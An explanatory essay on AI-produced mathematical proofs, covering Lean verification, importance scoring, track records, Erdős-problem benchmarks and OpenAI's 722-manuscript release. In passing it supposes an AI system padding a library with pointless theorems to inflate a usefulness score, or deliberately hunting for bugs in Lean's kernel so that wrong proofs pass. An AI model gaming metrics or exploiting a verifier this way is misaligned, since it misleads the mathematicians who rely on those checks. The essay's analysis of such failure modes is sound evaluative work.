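According to Physics World, David Bessis, a mathematician turned science writer, thinks that checking AI proofs with Lean may deprive people of some or all of the insight they would normally get from a new proof, because they can't always follow a proof that Lean accepts. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, asked The Indian Express whether a theorem that somebody proves "in the woods", and nobody can understand, even counts as proven. She sees the intuition, techniques and new perspectives as part of the contribution, along with the statement.

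Going unread doesn't make a proof less valid, but it may make the proof less valuable, depending on what someone wants to do with the theorem.

| Purpose | Is a certified statement enough? |
|---|---|
| Use the theorem as a step in another proof | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one |
| Stop searching for a counterexample | Yes |
| Run an algorithm that the theorem says exists | Only if somebody can extract a usable one from the proof |
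| Strengthen the theorem or drop an assumption | Rarely, since this usually requires knowing where the proof uses each assumption |
| Apply the method to another problem | No |

The first use can be very valuable. Many papers prove theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. If the certification of Levent Alpöge's Lean proof is right, all those theorems now hold without that assumption, even though nobody is likely to read its 17 million lines of code. Similarly, Hakimoglu-Brown derived a new bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant from OpenAI's 7/8 boundary without checking OpenAI's proof.

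Unread proofs may also be useful in bulk. Tao told Quanta Magazine in April 2026 that mathematicians would be able to solve thousands of problems at once and "start doing statistical studies". They might learn, without reading every proof, which kinds of problem a given technique can solve. Michael Freedman, another Fields medallist, told the Stanford meeting that he would be fascinated by certified proofs of important statements that nobody understands, and compared their arrival to aliens landing.

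Bessis's objection is much stronger for isolated problems. If no other theorem depends on the answer to an obscure Erdős problem, most of what mathematicians could gain from a solution is in the proof's ideas, so a Lean file that nobody can follow gives them very little.

François Charton, who works for the AI company AxiomMath, replies that software could also translate a Lean proof back into lemmas and prose that a mathematician can use. Groups have already done some of this, using AI agents to reconstruct explanations from the Yang–Mills code. But a prose version can list the steps faithfully and still not explain why the proof works. Tao's test would be a good way to judge a reconstruction. A mathematician who has read only the reconstruction should be able to give the talk and answer questions.

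### Whether faster solutions harm mathematics

In a Caltech lecture called *Math 2.0* on 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI's release, Tao argued that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now does lasting damage to mathematics. According to The Indian Express, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution, and a premature automated solution may cut them short.

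Tao had been moving towards this view for months. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he thinks people who work slowly on a proof develop expertise, map the surrounding mathematics, find new directions for research, and leave a record of instructive dead ends. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he told the Stanford meeting that optimising for individual problems was beginning to conflict with the needs of mathematics as a whole. At the mathematicians' world congress in July, he noted that AI owes its success to mature theories and textbooks, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). If fewer people develop theories and write textbooks, AI systems may eventually have less to work with too.

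Many mathematicians share the concern. In September, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that labs using open problems as benchmarks could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues later signed it. Woit's explanation is that mathematicians reward people for solving problems as a proxy for new understanding. This proxy worked reasonably well when people usually had to understand a problem deeply to solve it.

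Two cases provide some evidence of the harm Tao describes. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* recounts that Stadlmann, a young mathematician, published a proof about gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published first. These cases resemble what happened to foliations in the 1970s, when people left a subject that still had good questions.

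Tao criticises "blind" optimisation for problem-solving "alone", so his criticism doesn't apply to a result that people then digest. For example, the AI solution to the unit distance problem came suddenly but led to new work within weeks. It contained a transferable method, and experts explained it in public on the day it was announced.

Michael Douglas, the Harvard researcher who later joined the Yang–Mills committee, thinks the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and rates it above the Navier–Stokes result. The Association for Human Mathematics, quoted in The Indian Express, denies that the release advances the subject at all. That position is hard to defend if even a few of the main theorems are correct, since others can build on their statements. But Douglas and Tao could both be right, because a release can contain extraordinary theorems and still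 discourage the people who would have developed the subject further.

The main uncertainty is whether mathematicians will come to understand the new proofs. If they do over the next few years, perhaps with help from AI, the harm will mostly be temporary. If young researchers leave the affected areas first, few people will be able to work through the proofs. Nobody has yet measured which is happening. A useful study would compare areas where AI solved many problems with similar areas where it solved few, and count the new questions, papers and doctoral students in each over several years.

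### Attempts to score importance

AI systems can now produce more results than experts can assess, which creates demand for automatic importance scores. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI made the first selection for its October release itself, publishing the results it judged significant enough. The newsletter thezvi adds that they include 90 of the top 500 open problems in a ranking called Proof of Atlas. That figure counts the first problem and the five-hundredth equally, and its meaning depends on how the ranking weighs age, consequences and other factors.

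*LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (Wong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that tries to score conjectures before anyone proves them. The system looks for areas with suggestive partial results, proposes conjectures, and scores each on three qualities: foundationality (whether it concerns basic structure instead of a detail), novelty (whether it differs from famous conjectures and their natural extensions), and potential significance (whether a proof could reorganise an area or help in others). The system also records reasons and possible problems with each score.

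The system then writes each surviving conjecture in Lean. All 20 candidates in the experiment were well formed, and none was an obvious duplicate. One tactic failed to settle any of them with a theorem from Mathlib. Aesop, a general tactic for automatic proof, also failed to prove any.

Wong and colleagues call these two proof checks probes, not final judgements, and the checks are very weak evidence of importance. A false conjecture always passes both, since it has no proof to find. The useless theorem about n³ − n + 24,000,007 would probably pass too. All 20 candidates passed, so the checks give no reason to prefer one over another. The case for the system's "problem taste" therefore depends on the scores for the three qualities, which need separate validation.

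*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, which Douglas co-wrote, lists ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics by itself. The system should propose new theorems and definitions, select a few as particularly interesting, and explain why. It should be able to produce a research programme as well as a proof, and to keep making discoveries as it adds earlier ones to its knowledge.

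One proposal is to call a theorem interesting if it makes other proofs shorter. Suppose a lemma takes 100 lines to prove, and 30 other theorems can each save 20 lines by using it. The library becomes 500 lines shorter. This saving is a sensible measure of one kind of usefulness, and a program can calculate it. But it favours lemmas that fit existing mathematics over ideas whose uses nobody has found yet. A system could also inflate this measure by adding 1,000 pointless theorems that save 20 lines each by using its lemma, for an apparent saving of 20,000 lines.

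The ninth criterion guards against this by requiring independent validation of the system's choices, including evaluation by people. The essay also has several AI models rate existing discovery systems against the list. This gives a quick first impression, but the models' ratings need checking too.

Another approach is to grade the problem before anybody solves it. For its collection of open problems, the research organisation Epoch AI has mathematicians judge how notable a solution would be, on a scale from moderately interesting to breakthrough. With the grade already set, an AI lab can't decide after its model solves a problem that the problem was important. But the grade doesn't reflect the quality of the proof, so an unreadable solution would earn the same credit as one with a brilliant new method, and an unexpected idea in the solution of a minor problem would earn too little.

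### Checking a score when importance shows late

We can validate an importance score by checking whether high-scoring results turn out to matter, but this can take a very long time. In *Terence Tao*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel points out that Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's model with the earth at the centre. A judge who scored the theories by their predictions would have wrongly preferred Ptolemy's.

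Judging by elegance could have gone wrong too. Kepler noticed that there were five gaps between the orbits of the six known planets, and that there are exactly five Platonic solids, the perfectly regular shapes such as the cube. He proposed that the solids fit between the spheres of the planets. The theory was false, but it was beautiful and connected geometry with astronomy, so it would probably have scored well for foundationality, novelty and significance.

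Researchers could test a scoring system by giving it mathematics papers from 1950, say, and comparing its scores with how much later mathematicians used each result. But a current language model's training data includes later work, so the model may recognise the famous theorems instead of judging them. A fair test needs a model trained only on text from before the papers' consequences were known. Later use is also an imperfect standard, because mathematicians cite fashionable work more often and may never notice a useful theorem published in an obscure journal.

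Such a test would need many examples because major results are rare. Suppose one proposed conjecture in 1,000 eventually becomes important, and a scoring system flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 conjectures, it would flag 9 important ones and about 500 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged conjectures would be important. The list could still be useful, since a conjecture on it would be about 18 times as likely to be important as one chosen at random. But a trial with 20 candidates couldn't distinguish this system from one that chose at random.

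Developers can also test a scoring system by publishing its scores now, leaving them unchanged, and later checking which results were used. The first evidence will favour results with quick applications, as in the unit distance case, where other mathematicians used related techniques within weeks. A result that nobody has used after five years may still find a use, so low scores will take much longer to check than high ones.

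## How reliably the method produces good results

A trial on 20 conjectures can't show whether an importance score works, and one correct proof is even weaker evidence about the system that produced it. If a developer tries 300 hard problems on a system that solves only one such problem in 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A reader who sees only one correct proof can't tell whether it came from that system or from one that solves nine problems in ten.

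To judge how reliably a method works, the reader needs to know the total number of attempts, including failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the solutions that AI users have announced so far "a numerator without a denominator" because that total is missing. They draw on a lecture at the mathematicians' world congress in which Terence Tao identified four weaknesses in the evidence. Developers announce successes but not failures, often keep costs to themselves, leave the amount of human guidance unclear, and rarely establish how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

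### When the record matters for a single claim

When a reader doesn't yet know whether a proof is correct, the system's record on other problems gives the starting odds. Past failures lower those odds, but they don't affect whether the proof is correct. A reader can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, to combine the odds with the outcome of a check.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 claimed proofs, and 5 per cent of them are right. A reviewer passes 95 per cent of the right proofs and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. On average, the reviewer accepts 47.5 right proofs and 95 wrong ones, so only about 33 per cent of the accepted proofs are right. Most are wrong even though the reviewer is quite good, because the system produces 19 wrong proofs for every right one.

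In general, the share of accepted proofs that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where p is the share of proofs that are right before the check, a is the share of right proofs that pass, and b is the share of wrong proofs that pass. If the reviewer lets through only 0.1 per cent of the wrong proofs, that is about one in the whole batch, and 98 per cent of the accepted proofs are right.

The table repeats the calculation for systems with different records. The check always passes 95 per cent of right proofs.

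| Right before the check | Right after a check that passes 10% of wrong proofs | Right after a check that passes 0.1% | Right after a check that passes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.9% |

When nobody has checked a proof, a reader has only the proof itself and the system's track record to go on. The track record still matters a great deal after a weak check, such as a quick reading or approval by an error-prone AI judge. It hardly matters after a very strong check, so a reader can trust that a kernel-checked proof is valid even if it came from a system that is nearly always wrong. Nobody has measured how often Lean's kernel accepts a wrong proof, so a figure such as one in a million is only an illustration, but the bugs found so far are hard to trigger by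 accident. The track record would matter again if an AI system deliberately looked for such bugs.

The kernel also does not settle the other questions. If a system has often proved an easier version of the problem it was given, readers should check its next formal statement closely, even if all its proofs compile.

The odds that a claim is correct, before anyone checks it, depend on the problem as well as the system. A model that is right about most routine lemmas may be wrong nearly every time it claims to have proved a famous conjecture. Judging such a claim by the model's success rate on lemmas would make it look far too credible.

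### Reliabilism and Ioannidis

Philosophers have a related theory of knowledge called reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. By this standard, believing an unchecked AI proof because it reads well is justified only if proofs that read well are usually right. A kernel's acceptance is a much more reliable basis for believing a proof.

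A well-known objection to reliabilism is that every belief can be attributed to many different processes. The same proof can be described as the work of an AI system, of GPT-6 Astra, or of GPT-6 Astra working on a graph theory problem with a $300 budget. Each description has a different success rate, and reliabilism doesn't specify which one to use. Anyone using a track record faces the same difficulty. A narrow description fits the case better, but there may be too few similar attempts to estimate a success rate.

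*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), by the physician John Ioannidis, applied the calculation above to medical research, with hypotheses instead of proofs and a test of statistical significance instead of a reviewer. If few of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, many of their significant results will be false, even if every researcher follows the rules. Ioannidis added that bias makes this worse, and so does having many teams test the same hypothesis, because only one of them needs a lucky result to publish. Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland replied that the claim in his title depended heavily on his assumptions about bias. Their criticism is a good reason to measure the calculation's inputs where possible, and a few studies of AI mathematics have started to do this.

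### Seven hundred Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of problems from Thomas Bloom's website, reports its failures in unusual detail. An AI verifier screened the model's answers before mathematicians graded them.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
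| Answers that people graded | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |

About 32 per cent of the graded answers were technically correct, so an answer that had passed only the AI verifier was more likely to be wrong than right. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not solve the intended problem, a fault that a proof assistant's kernel would not have caught. The graders assessed about 15 answers for each one that solved the intended problem.

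Of the 13 solutions, eight were already in the literature and five seemed new. Feng and colleagues arrived at this split in February 2026, when they revised the paper after deciding that the model's solution to problem 935 was a rediscovery. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits the system with only four new ones. The count of new results is less certain than the count of correct ones because it can keep falling as people search the literature.

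The 1.9 per cent figure (13 of 700) isn't the system's success rate on open problems, because most of the 13 turned out not to be open. People also graded only the answers that passed the verifier, which may have rejected some correct ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult, so the figure would be a poor guide to how the system would do on problems that many people had tried.

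The result also depends on what counts as one success. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then available in a public collection. The agent resolved nine statements, but these covered only seven problems because several belonged to the same problem. Only four of the seven were clearly resolved, so a press release could accurately report nine successes or four. Of the other three problems, the agent settled two of three parts of one, only a variant of another, and two of the three readings of an ambiguous word in the last.

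### A fixed list and a fixed budget

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid most of these difficulties. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each conjecture was stated in Lean before the test, and a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean.

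Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human guidance or internet access, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Comparator checked their proofs. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

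The fixed budget lowered Astra's score from three successes to two. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices, and Astra spent nearly twice as much as intended. When Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, they found that one success, a disproof of problem 1, had cost $405, so they excluded it. Without a limit set in advance, they could have counted it. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra planned its work around the wrong figures.

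Two successes are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. The sample isn't random, because Bloom chose the conjectures partly by taste, and seven concern one of his favourite subjects, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. People had also been using AI on the website's problems for months, so the list probably leaves out many that AI systems can solve easily.

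The score may also underestimate the models' mathematical ability, because they had to formalise everything they used. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the standard library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model might find such a proof and still run out of money before formalising it.

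### Repeated attempts and what they cost

Outside the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different software. Including the benchmark attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures in total.

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
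| 126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a smaller graph | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The repeats show that Astra's 3 per cent score is an average over problems with very different chances of success. It resolved problems 74 and 126 every time, but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others that it tried more than once. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a resolution costs about $10,000 on average, based on the benchmark's budget and success rate. This is reasonable for a batch of similar problems, but spending $10,000 on one of those 56 would probably not resolve it.

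Reporting only the successful attempts would make the results look much cheaper than they were. The cheapest successful attempts on the five problems cost $1,586 in total, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The lower figure shows what successful runs can cost, and the higher one is closer to what a laboratory would have to spend to find out which problems the system can solve.

The same omission makes many company announcements hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had given a cost for its successes but not the number of problems it had spent money on without solving. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize problems. A university group that read only about the Navier–Stokes proof could easily underestimate what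 a comparable search would cost.

Repeated attempts don't make a result less reliable if a reliable check selects the correct one. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of resolving problem 548 on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 96 per cent, and Comparator would reject the failures. With a weaker check, repeated attempts make a false success more likely. Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem at all, and an AI judge accepts 10 per cent of its wrong proofs. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A developer who makes 20 attempts and reports only an accepted proof will therefore usually announce a wrong proof.

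Human help can improve a model's record just as extra attempts can. If a problem has ten plausible strategies and only one works, a mathematician who suggests the right one may save the model nine failed attempts. The resulting proof is just as valid, but the success rate reflects the work of the mathematician and the model together. Someone who gives the model a similar problem without that advice should expect worse results.

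OpenAI's staff gave some help of this kind in the first round of First Proof. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the company later updated its submission and said it had a simple prompting strategy that generates proofs automatically. A fixed strategy is much easier to evaluate than a series of informal suggestions, because others can apply it to new problems and count the failures.

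### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI disclosed how many problems it posed to its internal model for its October release, and IBTimes Australia reports the number as roughly 4,000. The release contains 722 manuscripts, which form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI also published estimates of the computing it used, but not the prompts, the model's name or the failed attempts.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, which is only a rough indication of the success rate. OpenAI left out results it considered minor, so the model may have solved more problems than the release shows, but some of the published proofs may be wrong. The two numbers also count different things, because one group of results may answer several of the 4,000 problems or only part of one.

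According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve. A list of these problems would be much more useful than just knowing how many there were. Mathematicians could see whether the model solved the hard problems in a field or only the neglected ones, and they could use its record on similar problems when judging an unchecked proof. They would also learn which problems a strong model had seriously tried and failed to solve.

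Bloom's list offers a partial substitute. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. OpenAI's model had therefore solved at most 25 per cent of the list by then. Bloom published the list before the release, so nobody could have chosen it to flatter OpenAI. However, Epoch AI's page doesn't show which of the other 51 conjectures the model attempted. Such a record also goes out of date quickly, since Epoch AI's own attempts had produced only five solutions by the beginning of September.

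About 42 per cent of the release's main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification. The figures don't quite match, perhaps because partly formalised results were counted differently.

The share of manuscripts that are formally verified may vary between fields. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his speciality and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. He chose them by subject, so his figures don't describe the whole release, but a number theorist has less to rely on than the overall percentage suggests.

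OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Sources disagree about who found the problems. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Depending on which account is right, OpenAI's own checks either found the error too late or missed it.

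The 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release. This figure is not an error rate, because it includes minor corrections and leaves out any errors that nobody had found within a day. Since one mistake affected three manuscripts, the 722 papers are not independent tests of the model. Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company would keep adding corrections and formalisations to the repository, so any count of them should be dated. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

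The manuscripts without Lean proofs are probably less reliable than the release as a whole. Suppose a company tries to formalise 400 written proofs, of which 360 are right, and succeeds with half of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. That leaves 220 proofs unformalised, of which 40, or 18 per cent, are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the original batch. The effect would be smaller if OpenAI had never tried to formalise many of the manuscripts that lack Lean proofs. OpenAI could settle this by marking the manuscripts it tried and failed to formalise, and explaining why the attempts failed.

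A random audit would give a better estimate of the error rate. If experts carefully checked 60 unformalised manuscripts chosen at random and found no serious errors, the rate would probably be below one in 20, because at that rate the chance of finding none is only about 5 per cent. First Proof's referees read about 20 pages a day. At that pace, one person would need a week for a 100-page manuscript and more than a year for 60 such manuscripts. That is much less time than reading all 722 would take, and OpenAI could pay for it.

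### Rebuilding, rerunning and reconstructing

Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1 illustrates the three kinds of reproduction that Jiang and colleagues distinguish: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that found it, and reconstructing the argument independently.

The problem is about sets in which no two different selections of numbers have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In {3, 5, 6, 7}, the largest number is 7/16 of 2⁴, and the best earlier construction lowered the fraction to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like, so the answer is no.

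Rebuilding the proof means compiling the Lean file again and running the checker, which confirms that the file proves the formal statement. But even many successful rebuilds wouldn't show how often Astra finds such proofs, because they don't repeat the search.

*Rerunning* the process means giving the model the same problem, tools and budget again. Astra disproved problem 1 in two of four attempts. The failures show that a single attempt may not be enough, but they don't cast doubt on the two disproofs. Repeated runs can also show whether the model depends on one idea. After a brief look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same, while the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments.

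When a model is private, as with OpenAI's October manuscripts, outsiders can't test it directly and can only try the same problems on other models. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a commentator who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. This suggests that Astra's abilities may not have been essential to the result. But the people using those models already knew the answer, and knowing that a proof exists can make it much easier to find. A model may even have seen the published proof. Epoch AI can rule out that the models it has tested learned the solutions in training, because their latest published knowledge cutoff is June 2026 and nobody had solved any of the 68 conjectures by then.

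A person or another group *reconstructs* the argument by working through the ideas and producing a proof they can explain. Bloom did some of this for problem 1. While trying to understand Astra's proof, which used matrices, he reworked it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He also saw that the proof doesn't show how large n has to be for a given fraction, and that a little more work could probably show this.

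A reader may learn more from a proof's argument than the formal theorem states, as Problem 74 shows. A graph is a collection of points, some joined by lines, and a colouring must give joined points different colours. The problem concerns graphs in which any n points can be made colourable with two colours by deleting at most f(n) lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. Astra's Lean proof shows that for some f that grows without limit, three colours are always enough. It doesn't specify which f, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that the argument appears to work when f(n) is about log n / log log n.
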